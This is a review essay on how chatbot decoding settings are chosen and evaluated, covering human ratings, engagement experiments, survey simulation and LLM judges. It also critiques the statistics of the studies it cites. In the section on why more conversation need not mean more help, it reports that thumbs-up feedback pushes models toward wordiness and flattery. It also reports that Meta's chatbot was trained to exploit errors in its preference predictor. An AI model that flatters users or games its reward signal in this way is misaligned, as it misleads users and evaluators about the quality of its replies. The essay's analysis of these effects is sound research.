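*Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) describes Meena, a Google chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters. Its decoding method, called sample-and-rank, randomly samples 20 complete replies at a temperature of 0.88 and returns the one with the highest probability, adjusted for length.

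Raters marked whether each reply made sense and, if it did, whether it was specific to the conversation. The overall score is the average of the percentage of replies that made sense and the percentage that were specific. A program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok" scored 70 per cent for sense and 0 per cent for specificity, which gave it an overall score of 35 per cent.

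On a fixed set of prompts, choosing the most probable of 20 sampled replies scored about 10 points higher than using a single sample. Choosing from 400 made the replies less sensible than choosing from 20. The likelihood trap would explain this, because the most probable of 400 replies is closer to what beam search would find. When the prompt asked why Meena liked the ocean, one of the top replies from beam search was "I don't like the ocean. I love it."

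In live conversations of at least 14 turns, sample-and-rank scored 72 per cent. Top-k sampling with k = 40 and a temperature of 1 raised this to 74. About a third of conversations with the basic version contained repetition across turns, usually towards the end. Adding a rule that discards repetitive candidates raised the score to 79, compared with 86 for people. When Adiwardana and colleagues evaluated the same version seven times, the scores had a standard deviation of 1 point, so the gain from top-k could be noise, but the gain from the repetition rule is probably real. The version that scored 79 also filtered out offensive replies, which may have affected its score.

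A minimum reply length can also make a large difference. Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020) developed BlenderBot at Facebook and found that beam search made its replies too short (*Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*). Using a 2.7-billion-parameter version, they compared ordinary beam search with beam search that required a minimum number of tokens in each reply.

| Minimum length | Preferred the minimum | Preferred no minimum |
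|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 52% | 48% |
| 10 tokens | 68% | 32% |
| 20 tokens | 83% | 17% |
| 40 tokens | 82% | 18% |

Each row is based on about 140 comparisons, and all results but the first are statistically significant. A rule against repeated three-token sequences won 59 to 41, which the paper reports as not significant. However, these raters read conversations between two copies of the chatbot instead of talking with it themselves, and chose the speaker they would prefer for a long conversation. A reader may enjoy a detailed reply that would annoy someone typing on a phone. The model's normal replies were also probably so short that almost any extra detail helped, whereas current chatbots tend to write too much.

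### Tests on users of deployed chatbots

Chai is an app on which people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) tested a method on Chai that resembles Meena's. The software draws four replies from the chatbot and returns the one that a second model, trained on records of users' behaviour, predicts will be most engaging. Meena's method returns the most probable reply instead. The method used on Chai does not change the chatbot itself, a 6-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on novels.

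In a 30-day experiment, Irvine and colleagues randomly assigned new users to a version without selection or one of three versions with it. One chose the reply most likely to keep the conversation going, another chose the reply least likely to make the user press the button for a new one, and the third combined both aims. The table shows the change compared with no selection. Retention is the share of users still active on day 30.

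| Reply chosen to | Conversation length | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the user talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| Avoid a request for a new reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Do both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The version that lengthened conversations the most had the smallest gain in retention, so a team that measured only conversation length would have picked the wrong version for retaining users. The stated uncertainty in the retention figures is about 4.5 points, so the difference between the first two rows is probably real.

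Choosing from 16 replies instead of 4 lengthened conversations by a further 13.6 per cent, but quadrupled the computation needed to generate the replies. Irvine and colleagues also found that adding one second of artificial delay shortened conversations by 3 per cent, and adding two seconds shortened them by 6 per cent. A live test of a slow decoding method therefore measures people's patience as well as their opinion of the replies. The paper still has "X%" where some results should be, which is a reason for some caution about the rest.

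No company appears to have published a test from 2025 or 2026 that changed only the decoding settings for real users. In *CharacterFlywheel*, the closest recent work, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 versions of Meta's character chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After the public launch, they compared each of eight new versions with the existing one in a seven-day experiment, typically with 10 per cent of traffic going to each. Seven of the eight increased engagement, and the best result was a 19.4 per cent rise in use per active user. The versions differed in training, so these results do not show the effect of changing the decoding method.

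The work does show that repetition persists in models much larger than those of 2019. Meta's chatbots, which had 70 billion parameters, sometimes repeated themselves until they reached the length limit and overused phrases such as "OMG" and "mind blown". Nie and colleagues dealt with both problems mainly through training and report 57.8 per cent fewer endless loops and 60 per cent fewer stock phrases.

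They also found that the model copied the style of earlier turns. The average number of emojis per reply rose from 0.2 to 0.48 even when they hid emojis from the model that scored replies during training, and they attribute this rise to emojis in the conversation history. An odd phrase from random sampling can affect later replies through the same kind of copying.

### Why more conversation need not mean more help

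Measuring conversation length can make a failed exchange look better than one in which the person got a good answer and left. A person who asks which platform a train leaves from needs one reply, and a wrong or vague answer makes the conversation longer. In one of Meena's test conversations, the chatbot began to answer everything with a wish to visit Japan. Its partner asked, "are you lying to me?" and then sent three more messages, two of them complaints.

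A reply can also prolong a conversation without being useful. Selecting for replies that people answer will presumably favour those that end in a question, even if the question serves no purpose. Chai's users come for entertainment, so they may want a longer chat, but in a medical or customer-service chatbot the same selection rule could reward needlessly long conversations.

Retention has a similar weakness. People return to a chatbot because it solved their problem, but also out of habit or loneliness, or because the problem is still there. *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), which compares chatbots in live experiments, states that retention may not match what researchers really want to measure. It then measures engagement by average time spent per visitor, which has the same weakness as conversation length.

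Users' ratings are a limited guide to the quality of replies. On Chai, 84.3 per cent of user ratings were the maximum of four stars, which makes it hard to distinguish good replies from excellent ones. When Irvine and colleagues selected replies by their predicted chance of receiving four stars, conversations became only 1.2 per cent longer, with an uncertainty of 2.5 percentage points.

Nie and colleagues found that Meta's users rarely gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question but often gave one to the final answer. A model that learns from these reactions favours wordy answers over questions, even when asking first would lead to a better answer. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and compliments are common, so the model also learns to favour flattery.

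Even a careful prediction of what users want can fail when a developer optimises a chatbot too strongly for it. For the twelfth version of Meta's chatbot, a preference model predicted that users would prefer the new replies in 70.7 per cent of comparisons on user traffic, the highest figure after the launch, but use per active user fell by 2.9 per cent in the live experiment. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had trained the chatbot to exploit errors in the predictor, and now treat a predicted win rate above 65 per cent as a warning sign. Selecting among sampled replies carries the same risk, which grows with the number of candidates because a larger pool is more likely to contain a reply that the predictor overrates.

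## Comparing outputs with what people wrote or answered

Ratings depend on who the raters are, and engagement figures depend on what users want from a chatbot. Some researchers avoid both measures and instead compare a model's output with what people have already written or answered. These comparisons measure how closely the output resembles what people write, or how well it matches the spread of their answers, rather than what people prefer.

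### One human reply as the standard

Furniturewala and colleagues applied this approach to conversation, using the base and chat-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B. They took 2,640 text-message conversations from the BOLT collection, each 5 to 125 turns long. They also used 5,357 negotiations of 5 to 28 turns, in which crowdworkers played the buyer and seller of an item from a real Craigslist listing. The model received the opening turns of a conversation and wrote the next message for whichever person was due to speak, then did the same for each remaining turn.

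Six measures compared each generated message with the one the person had actually sent:

- Politeness covers 21 features, such as gratitude and hedging.
- Negotiation covers eight cues, such as claims, premises and comparisons.
- Self-concept covers whether the message expresses autonomy, competence or a connection to others.
- Empathy covers whether it expresses concern for someone.
- Verbosity is the difference in length.
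- Semantic similarity is how close the two messages are in meaning, according to an automatic score called BERTScore.

The first four are penalties that increase as the two messages' features differ more, so lower is better for them and for verbosity. Semantic similarity is the only measure for which higher is better.

Small trained models, rather than human raters, detected self-concept and empathy in the outputs. The empathy detector was trained on 1,860 short texts written in response to news stories. It scored 0.71 on held-out examples, where 1 is perfect, and may well do worse on negotiations over items such as a sofa.

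Comparing each output with a single human reply also favours less varied output. Suppose that 60 per cent of people would answer a message with advice and 40 per cent with sympathy, and that a model matches this split exactly. If it samples its reply, it gives the same kind of reply as the one recorded person 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52 per cent of the time. If it always gives advice, it matches 60 per cent of the time, although it never gives the sympathy that 40 per cent of people would. Cautious settings should therefore do well on these measures even if they make the chatbot less like people in general.

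### The reported effect of each setting

The table shows the average change in the six measures, compared with a baseline that Furniturewala and colleagues describe as greedy decoding. They averaged over both models and both sets of conversations. A positive figure means the outputs were closer to the human messages than the baseline's were.

| Beam width | Change | Top-p | Change | Top-k | Change |
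|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +3.82% | 0 | +2.35% | 1 | +1.64% |
| 4 | +1.37% | 0.5 | −1.80% | 20 | −3.21% |
| 6 | −2.33% | 0.6 | +1.85% | 30 | −5.02% |
| 8 | +0.21% | 0.7 | +2.50% | 40 | −1.19% |
| | | 0.8 | −5.66% | 50 | −1.33% |
| | | 0.9 | −3.09% | 60 | −0.55% |
| | | 1 | −2.67% | 70 | +2.99% |

They conclude that narrow beams and low values of p bring a chatbot closest to human conversation, and suggest combining the two. They find no trend for top-k.

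Their explanations don't fit the figures well. They attribute the drop at p = 1 to the least likely tokens in the vocabulary, but p = 0.8 excludes those tokens and did twice as badly. They also suggest that wide beams bring in obscure, improbable words, but Garces Arias and colleagues found that a width of 50 produced highly probable, repetitive text.

Scores for neighbouring settings also differ by implausibly large amounts. Raising k from 60 to 70 adds only ten tokens that the model rarely chooses, yet the score rises by 3.5 points. The score falls by more than 8 points between p = 0.7 and p = 0.8. The table gives no margins of error, but these jumps suggest they would be wide.

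### Two settings that should equal the baseline

Top-k with k = 1 and top-p with p = 0 are both equivalent to greedy decoding, so they should score exactly zero in the table, but they score +1.64 and +2.35 per cent. This unexplained discrepancy is about as large as the gains for p = 0.6 and p = 0.7, which are the basis for the advice to use a low p.

For the chat-tuned model, k = 1 and p = 0 both score 0.203 for verbosity and 0.640 for semantic similarity, and they differ by at most 0.001 on the other measures. The baseline scores 0.232 and 0.622, so it probably did not use greedy decoding. Many models come with default sampling settings that the software applies unless the user switches them off. This would produce the pattern, though Furniturewala and colleagues do not discuss this explanation.

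If the results for k = 1 and p = 0, about +2 per cent, reflect the true result for greedy decoding, the gain from two beams shrinks to somewhat under 2 points, and p = 0.6 and p = 0.7 become roughly equal to greedy decoding.

Even the two greedy settings give different results on the base model. Its negotiation score is 0.073 with p = 0 and 0.082 with k = 1, improvements of 28 and 20 per cent on the baseline of 0.102. Because the overall figure weights the six percentages equally, this difference of 0.009 on one measure changes the model's total by about 1.5 points.

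The appendix also contradicts the main table. In the table, p = 0.5 is 1.80 per cent worse than the baseline, but in the appendix it improves the chat-tuned model by 1.40 per cent and the base model by 3.73. Averaging the six percentage changes from the detailed scores gives similar improvements of 1.39 and 3.84. The same arithmetic gives about −1.3 per cent for p = 0.7, where the table has +2.50, and about −1.6 for p = 0.6, where it has +1.85. Calculating the percentages separately for each set of conversations before averaging could explain part of the discrepancy. The recommended values of p look better or worse than the baseline depending on which figures one uses.

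A third conflict is between Furniturewala and colleagues' conclusions and the regression they ran to check them. They read the regression as showing that a higher p is associated with politeness, negotiation and verbosity closer to people's, which is the opposite of what they advise. They also read it as showing that longer conversations are associated with worse scores on these three measures, but elsewhere they report that the models mostly came closer to people as conversations went on. Both contradictions would disappear if the regression predicted the raw scores, on which lower is better, and they had read the signs of the coefficients backwards.

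Chat training had a clearer effect than decoding on two of the measures, empathy and similarity in meaning. On both, every configuration of the chat-tuned model came closer to the human messages than any configuration of the base model. The chat-tuned model's self-concept score stayed between 0.665 and 0.668 under all 19 configurations, so it would have been little help in choosing between them.

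The study's question is sensible, and its conversations are much closer to a chatbot's work than news articles are. But developers should not use these numbers to choose a decoding method. Repeating the greedy run a few times, as an A/A test, would have shown how much of the variation in the table is noise.

### What temperature can repair

The appendix contains none of the temperature results promised in the main text. Researchers who compare a model with the spread of people's answers have studied temperature more than any other setting. They usually have the model complete a survey or experiment many times, as if it were many different people.

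Suppose that 60 per cent of people answer yes to a question and 40 per cent answer no, while a model gives yes a probability of 90 per cent. The model's odds are 9 to 1 and people's are 1.5 to 1. Temperature raises the odds to the power 1/T, so the two match when

9^(1/T) = 1.5, which gives T = ln 9 / ln 1.5 ≈ 5.4

Now suppose the model has the answers the wrong way round and gives "no" a probability of 90 per cent. The table shows the share of "yes" answers in both cases and the total variation distance from people's answers, where 0 is a perfect match.

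| Temperature | Yes, if the model prefers yes | Distance | Yes, if the model prefers no | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | 0.39 | 1% | 0.59 |
| 1 | 90% | 0.30 | 10% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 75% | 0.15 | 25% | 0.35 |
| 5.4 | 60% | 0.00 | 40% | 0.20 |
| Extremely high | 50% | 0.10 | 50% | 0.10 |

No temperature makes yes the majority answer in the second case, because temperature never changes the ranking of the options. As it rises, the probabilities only approach equality, a limit that *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) describes. The distance still falls with each increase. Researchers may therefore find that a higher temperature brings a model closer to people when its answers have only become more random. Comparing the result with answers drawn purely at random would reveal this. Here, a coin toss would score 0.10.

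A temperature of 5.4 is also impractical if it applies to every token the model writes, because it would flatten the probabilities across the whole vocabulary and the model would mostly produce nonsense. Researchers can avoid this by reading the probabilities of the permitted answers directly and applying the temperature only to those. Chatbot users can't do this because they see only the text the model writes.

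Large models often need a higher temperature to match the spread of human answers, because they put too much probability on one answer. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) found this when it fitted a temperature to people's answers to exam questions. The larger models gave almost all the probability to a single option.

How much a fitted temperature helps depends on the model. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, it cut the average gap between predicted and actual shares from 0.28 to 0.07 for GPT-4 and from 0.20 to 0.06 for GPT-3.5, but only from 0.13 to 0.11 for Llama 3 70B. On opinion surveys, too, the two GPT models improved and Llama gained much less. The temperature was fitted to the human answers, so these figures show the most that adjusting it can help. A researcher couldn't count on the same improvement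 for a survey nobody has taken yet.

Pavlovic and Poesio (2024), in *Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions*, also found that simple changes to settings can bring a model's answers closer to people's on subjective labelling tasks. They tested GPT-3.5 at temperatures near 0, at 0.8 and at 2, on 101 examples per dataset. Each sampling-based estimate used ten answers. At that sample size, if the true split is 60 to 40, chance alone typically moves the observed share by about 15 percentage points, so only averages over many examples are informative.

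### Lower temperatures and survey averages

Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues tested how well models predict answers to the World Values Survey in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (May 2026). They used 12 models, from small open ones to versions of GPT 5.4 and Gemini, and 35 questions on topics such as religion, family and trust in the police, across ten countries including Ghana, Japan, Moldova and the United Kingdom. They read the probability of each permitted answer directly, which rules out invalid replies, and measured the error in the predicted average answer for each country.

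Abels and colleagues found that lowering the temperature below 1 increased the error with every prompting method. They plot this as a curve but don't report numerical values. They note that a temperature of 0.3, which an earlier study had used, was worse than the default.

Temperature is meant to control variety, but it also affects the average because answers on a scale from 1 to 4 can spread further in one direction than in the other. Suppose a model gives answers 1 to 4 probabilities of 5, 85, 8 and 2 per cent, for an average of 2.07. Greedy decoding always gives 2, so the average falls to 2.00. A temperature of 2 widens the spread and pulls the average towards the middle of the scale, to 2.22.

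Abels and colleagues correct for this with an extra factor. If pₖ is the original probability of answer k and rₖ is its position on the scale, the new probability is proportional to

pₖ^(1/T) × exp(β × rₖ)

where β takes whatever value keeps the average unchanged. In the example, β is about −0.25.

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5% | 85% | 8% | 2% | 2.07 |
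| Temperature 2 | 14% | 59% | 18% | 9% | 2.22 |
| Temperature 2 with correction | 19% | 61% | 15% | 6% | 2.07 |

The temperature for each question was chosen using only the other questions, which is a fairer test than fitting and testing on the same answers. The corrected distributions came much closer to the human ones. The method is designed to preserve the average, so it cannot correct an average that is wrong.

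### Higher temperatures in operations experiments

Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, found that raising the temperature well above 1 helped. They had models take part in nine published experiments on business decisions, such as bidding in auctions and forecasting demand. In one, the participant runs a shop for 25 days and decides each morning how many widgets to stock, while the sum of three dice sets the day's demand. The human data came from a large project that had replicated the experiments at several sites.

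They measured the gap with the Wasserstein distance, which is the average amount answers would have to move along the scale to turn one set into the other. If half of the people order 8 widgets and half order 12, while a model always orders 10, the averages are identical but the distance is 2. Most of the gap they found was a difference in spread like this one. For Llama 70B, spread accounted for more than 70 per cent of the distance in four of the nine experiments.

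They then tested the chat-tuned model Qwen 32B at nine temperatures from 0.5 to 4, each with 16 choices of top-p, min-p or top-k. This made 144 configurations and more than four million exchanges with the model. The distance generally fell as the temperature rose. The best settings they found reduced it by 12 to 76 per cent, depending on the experiment, and by 4 to 51 per cent for the smaller Qwen 7B. With tuned settings, Qwen 32B matched the default versions of GPT-4 and a larger Qwen model in most of the experiments.

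These reductions probably overstate what a researcher would gain in practice. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao chose the settings that came closest to the human answers and then reported the distance from those same answers. Picking the best of many noisy results makes it look better than it is, as in the min-p dispute. They reduced the noise by running each configuration three times, but they tested the rival models only at their default settings. The best temperature was about 3 in one experiment and 3.5 or 4 in another, so the settings from one experiment may not suit the next.

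At temperatures above 1.5, the share of simulations that produced usable numbers often dropped sharply, even though the software allowed three attempts at each answer. In the widget experiment, no configuration completed all three runs at 3.5 or 4. The comparison covers only runs that finished, so it leaves out failures that a chatbot's users would have seen.

*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reports the same trade-off for simulated survey respondents. At low temperatures, several questions received nearly the same answer every time. Higher temperatures largely fixed this but produced many more invalid answers, and the researchers settled on 0.9.

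### Two studies that found little effect

Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Expressing Social Emotions*, gave six models a psychology survey that 598 people had already answered. Participants had rated from 1 to 6 how strongly they would express emotions such as pride, guilt and anger in four everyday situations. The models answered each question 190 times as a person from the United States, Mexico or Chile.

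The effective number of ratings, which is the exponential of the entropy, measures the variety of the answers. It equals 1 if every answer is the same and 6 if all six ratings are equally common. For the United States, the effective number was 4.94 for people and averaged 2.79 for the models.

The researchers then raised each model's temperature to the highest value at which it still answered properly: 1.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1, and 1 for the open models Phi, Mistral and Qwen. Variety hardly changed in most models. The exception was Qwen. When it answered as an American, its variety rose by the equivalent of 3.4 ratings, which made it about as varied as people.

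Yet Qwen's answers then agreed less with the human findings. Bhattacharyya and colleagues gave a model one point for each human pattern it reproduced, such as Latin Americans being more expressive overall, and subtracted one for each it reversed. Qwen's score fell from 4 to 1. Its answers had become more varied without matching the human ones more often, much like those of the second model in the yes-or-no example.

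The GPT model accepted only its default temperature, so its "high-temperature" run was a repeat, and the results indicate roughly how much scores vary by chance. Its agreement score fell by one point, and its variety for Chile rose by 0.135, which the published table marks as statistically significant. Changes of that size in the other models are therefore not evidence that temperature had an effect, but Qwen's changes are much larger.

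Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026), in *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences*, lowered the temperature instead. They collected 29 tests in which companies had asked people to choose between designs, mostly for websites and apps, with 2,073 participants and 78 choices in total. They gave GPT-4.1 the same images and had it simulate the participants.

| Setting | Choices on which the model differed significantly from people |
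|---|---|
| Temperature 1, top-p 1 | 44% |
| Temperature 0.2 | 41% |
| Top-p 0.2 | 38% |

Neither change was statistically significant. With only 78 choices, the comparison could easily have missed a real difference of 10 percentage points, so it rules out a large effect but not a moderate one. Kuric and colleagues did not test temperatures above 1, because they expected the answers to be incoherent.

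In this study the model's votes were also too evenly spread, the opposite of the problem in the operations experiments. On a scale where 1 means every design is equally popular, the average score was 0.93 for the model's votes and 0.86 for people's. Reducing the temperature to 0.2 should have made the model's votes more concentrated, but the score was 0.94.

### Where the variety comes from

A likely reason is that Kuric and colleagues described the whole audience to the model and had it write the answers of 20 participants in a single reply. After several votes for one design, the most probable next vote may well be for another, because 20 real people would disagree to some extent. Even greedy decoding can therefore produce a varied list, so temperature makes little difference.

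When the model simulated one person at a time, the variety score dropped from 0.93 to 0.28, and the model differed from people on 91 per cent of the choices. A higher temperature would have had more room to help there, but the researchers changed the temperature only for the batches of 20.

Variety can also come from the prompts. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) matched each simulated survey respondent to a real one and found that the average and spread of the simulated answers stayed almost the same at three temperatures, while individual simulated respondents' answers changed noticeably more. If the descriptions of respondents in the prompts differ enough, they can produce most of the spread by themselves, and the random changes from temperature largely cancel out.

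In the operations experiments, by contrast, every simulated participant in the same role began with the same instructions. Differences between them could come only from random sampling or later events, such as dice rolls, so temperature had a large effect.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues also repeated identical prompts, but tried a much narrower range of temperatures. If a model gives one of two answers a probability of 99.9 per cent at a temperature of 1, raising the temperature to 1.5 only reduces that to 99.0 per cent, while raising it to 4 reduces it to about 85 per cent. The researchers could not simply raise the temperature further, because at 1.5 more than 70 per cent of the open models' answers already broke the required format.

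The results also depend on the choice of measure. In *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?*, Lee and Wang (2026) gave models a real person's answers to one personality questionnaire and had them fill in another as that person. Lee and Wang then checked whether the two sets of answers were related as they were in a panel of 2,058 people. The table shows the average error in the correlation, where correlations range from −1 to 1.

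| Model | Default temperature | 0.2 higher | 0.4 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.406 | 0.461 | 0.473 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.254 | 0.334 | 0.363 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.228 | 0.275 | 0.314 |

The error rose with temperature in all three models, although the test covered only six pairs of questionnaires with 40 simulated people each. A higher temperature can widen the spread of answers to each question while making each simulated person's answers less consistent, so studies of spread and of correlations may support opposite conclusions about the same temperature.

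Random variation in a model's answers differs from disagreement between people. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) notes that people disagree because of differences in perception, culture and context, whereas temperature only changes how widely the model spreads probability across possible answers. Someone who distrusts the police will probably also distrust the courts, but a simulated person whose answers vary only through random sampling may trust one and not the other by chance.

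In Lee and Wang's study, giving a model information about the person it was simulating helped restore variety to its answers, and raising the temperature never produced a comparable improvement. On one questionnaire with five possible answers, the entropy of Llama's answers was 1.24 bits without this information, compared with 2.20 for real people. When Llama was given one person's answers to a different questionnaire for each simulation, its entropy rose to 2.01 at the same temperature.

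## Automatic judges in place of human raters

Collecting human ratings or answers is slow and expensive, so many researchers have a language model rate the replies instead. With this judge model, they can test far more decoding methods on far more prompts than they could with a panel of human raters. The model's ratings indicate what people prefer only as far as they match human ratings, and the two can differ when decoding changes features such as the length of a reply.

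### From a judge model to a win rate

To compare two chatbots, researchers give the judge a prompt with a reply from each and ask which reply is better. They repeat this for every prompt and calculate the win rate, usually counting a tie as half a win. The order of the replies can influence the judge. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured the reply in the top position by 4.7 per cent, while people showed almost no such bias. Careful researchers therefore ask twice, reversing the order the second time. Alternatively, the judge scores each reply separately and the higher score wins.

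AlpacaEval, a widely used set of 805 instructions, compares every chatbot with the same reference replies. A method's win rate is therefore the share of prompts on which it beat the reference, and does not directly measure how it would do against another method. Two methods with win rates of 81.24 and 76.40 per cent, for example, have odds of beating the reference of 4.33 to 1 and 3.24 to 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a common assumption about such comparisons, the first method's odds of beating the second are 4.33 / 3.24 = 1.34 to 1, so it would win about 57 per cent of direct comparisons.

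### Fourteen decoding methods on Llama 2

In 2024, Shi and colleagues tested eight deterministic and six sampling methods on the base and chat-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B. The tasks included coding, school maths, translation, summarising, writing factual biographies and continuing articles. Llama 2 is several generations old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

With the base model, deterministic methods generally did best on tasks with a right answer. On one set of coding problems, the best deterministic method solved 21.2 per cent, while the worst sampling method solved 7.8 per cent. Sampling did better on news articles. On MAUVE, which measures resemblance to human text, every sampling method scored at least 95 and greedy decoding scored 40.

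Only the chat-tuned model was tested on AlpacaEval, which compared its replies with those of Text-Davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The table omits close variants of two methods, which scored 79.88 and 78.63.

| Method | Setting | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive decoding | penalty 0.9 | 81.24% |
| Frustratingly simple decoding | penalty 0.2 | 80.50% |
| Contrastive search | penalty 0.1 | 79.88% |
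| η-sampling | η = 0.0006 | 79.38% |
| Typical sampling | 0.95 | 78.26% |
| Top-p | p = 0.8 | 78.01% |
| Beam search | width 8 | 77.89% |
| Temperature | T = 0.5 | 77.76% |
| Top-k | k = 5 | 77.39% |
| Greedy | none | 76.40% |
| Mirostat | target 5 | 75.53% |
| DoLa | later layers | 55.40% |

Frustratingly simple decoding penalises tokens that a very simple model built from the text so far would predict. η-sampling discards tokens whose probability is below a threshold that depends on the entropy, and mirostat adjusts the number of candidates to keep the text's predictability close to a chosen target. DoLa resembles contrastive decoding but compares the model's last layer with an earlier one, so it needs no second model. Shi and colleagues found that DoLa often failed to end its replies properly, which probably explains its very low score.

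The paper concludes that deterministic methods follow instructions better, which challenges the usual practice of sampling with temperature or top-p. But greedy decoding, the simplest deterministic method, came third from last at following instructions. It was also slightly worse than temperature and top-p sampling on the accuracy of biographies, where beam search did best. Any advantage is therefore limited to particular deterministic methods.

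### Which gaps are larger than chance

With 805 prompts, a win rate of 78 per cent has a standard error of

√(0.78 × 0.22 / 805) = 0.0146

or about 1.5 percentage points. If the errors of two methods are independent, the difference between their win rates has a standard error of about 2 points. DoLa's shortfall of more than 20 points is far too large to be chance. Contrastive decoding leads greedy decoding by 4.8 points, or 2.4 standard errors, which would be significant if it were the only comparison. Its leads over top-p (3.2 points) and η-sampling (1.9 points) would not be, and neither would top-p's lead over greedy decoding (1.6 points).

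The lead over greedy decoding is also less impressive because it is one of the largest of many gaps. If 13 methods were equally good and had independent errors of this size, the best would typically score nearly 5 points above the worst. The actual difference among the 13 methods other than DoLa is 5.7 points.

This test is somewhat too strict because every method was tested on the same prompts. If two methods tend to win and lose on the same prompts, the difference between them is less noisy than the calculation assumes. If the results for contrastive and greedy decoding had a correlation of 0.5, contrastive decoding's lead would exceed three standard errors. Calculating the actual correlation would require the results for each prompt, not just the win rates.

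Tuning may also have inflated the scores. Shi and colleagues report each method at its best setting for each task, after trying one setting for greedy decoding, five for contrastive decoding and nine for temperature. If five settings are equally good and their errors are independent, the highest score will be about 1.7 points too high on average. However, the settings listed for AlpacaEval match those for the biography task for at least 12 of the 13 methods that have a setting. They may therefore have tuned on only one of the two tasks, in which case the AlpacaEval scores could be free of this bias.

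Contrastive search scored 3.5 points higher than greedy decoding, although with a penalty of only 0.1 it usually chooses a different token only when two are nearly tied. Such a small change could conceivably improve the replies that much, but noise seems at least as likely an explanation. Based on this table, it would be reasonable to avoid DoLa and to test contrastive decoding again. The order of the other methods is not informative.

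### Less variation after chat tuning

The decoding method affected the chat-tuned model's scores much less than the base model's. Shi and colleagues measured this effect as the standard deviation of the 14 methods' scores, expressed as a percentage of their average.

| Llama 2 model | Coding | Arithmetic | News text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, base | 25.8% | 23.1% | 28.8% |
| 13B, base | 21.4% | 18.7% | 20.0% |
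| 70B, base | 15.2% | 11.9% | 16.0% |
| 7B, chat-tuned | 9.1% | 6.3% | 8.8% |
| 13B, chat-tuned | 2.7% | 4.1% | 7.5% |
| 70B, chat-tuned | 3.7% | 2.3% | 6.0% |

They conclude that larger models also depend less on the decoding method. For base models, this holds if the spread in scores between methods is measured as a percentage of the average score, but not if it is measured in points. From 7B to 70B, the standard deviation on arithmetic doubled from 3.3 to 6.8 points, but the average score rose faster, from 14 to 57 per cent. A user who chose a bad method would therefore have lost more correct answers with the 70B base model than with the 7B one.

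Chat tuning reduced variation in both absolute and relative terms. In arithmetic, the standard deviation fell from 3.3 to 1.6 points at 7B and from 6.8 to 1.2 points at 70B. Summaries were an exception, with about as much relative variation after chat tuning as before.

After chat tuning, average next-token entropy fell on coding (from 1.21 to 0.39) and arithmetic (from 1.05 to 0.27) as well as on news text. Greedy decoding also became far less repetitive. On news text, its score for variety of word sequences rose from 1.8 to 87.7 out of 100, close to the scores for sampling.

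### The cost of one setting for every task

A chatbot receives many kinds of requests, and its developer usually can't tune the decoding for each. To estimate how much using a single setting lowers scores, Shi and colleagues expressed every score as a percentage of the best result on that task and averaged the percentages across tasks. They then compared each method's average using the best setting for each task with its average using the one setting that worked best overall.

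Temperature sampling on the base model lost 11.6 points this way, and contrastive decoding lost 9.4. Temperature sampling lost points because no single temperature suits both tasks with a right answer, where the tuned values were between 0.1 and 0.4, and open-ended text, where they were 0.8 or 0.9. Top-p lost only 1 point, but mainly because it did poorly on tasks with a right answer at every setting tested.

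On the chat-tuned model, temperature lost 3.9 points and contrastive decoding lost 3.4. Beam search with a width of 8 lost 1.4 and averaged 95 per cent of the best results, compared with 91 for temperature and 88 for greedy decoding. A method that performs best when tuned for each task may therefore be a poor default.

Speed also matters, since users of a live chatbot have to wait for the reply. In the same study, contrastive search took 1.5 to 2 times as long as greedy decoding, and the ratio grew with the length of the text. Contrastive decoding took about 1.4 times as long at every length, while sampling added almost no time.

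### Decoding the judge's own score

A judge also produces its score by decoding. Suppose it rates two replies from 1 to 5 and assigns these probabilities, with none for 1 or 2:

| Reply | Score 3 | Score 4 | Score 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 50% | 40% | 4.3 |
| B | 40% | 50% | 10% | 3.7 |

With greedy decoding, the judge gives replies A and B a 4 each, so they tie. If it samples one score for each reply, A wins 56 per cent of the time, B wins 11 per cent and the rest are ties. Averaging the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, gives A 4.3 and B 3.7, so A always wins.

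*LLM-EVAL* (Lin and Chen, 2023) compared greedy decoding with sampling a single score. An early version of Claude scored chatbot replies from 0 to 5 for appropriateness, content, grammar and relevance. Its greedy scores had an average correlation of 0.384 with human ratings, compared with 0.328 for scores sampled with top-p at 0.9. The correlation was higher for greedy scores on all four criteria in both collections of conversations. Lin and Chen suggest that greedy decoding produces more focused output, but a simpler explanation is that a single random draw adds noise to every score.

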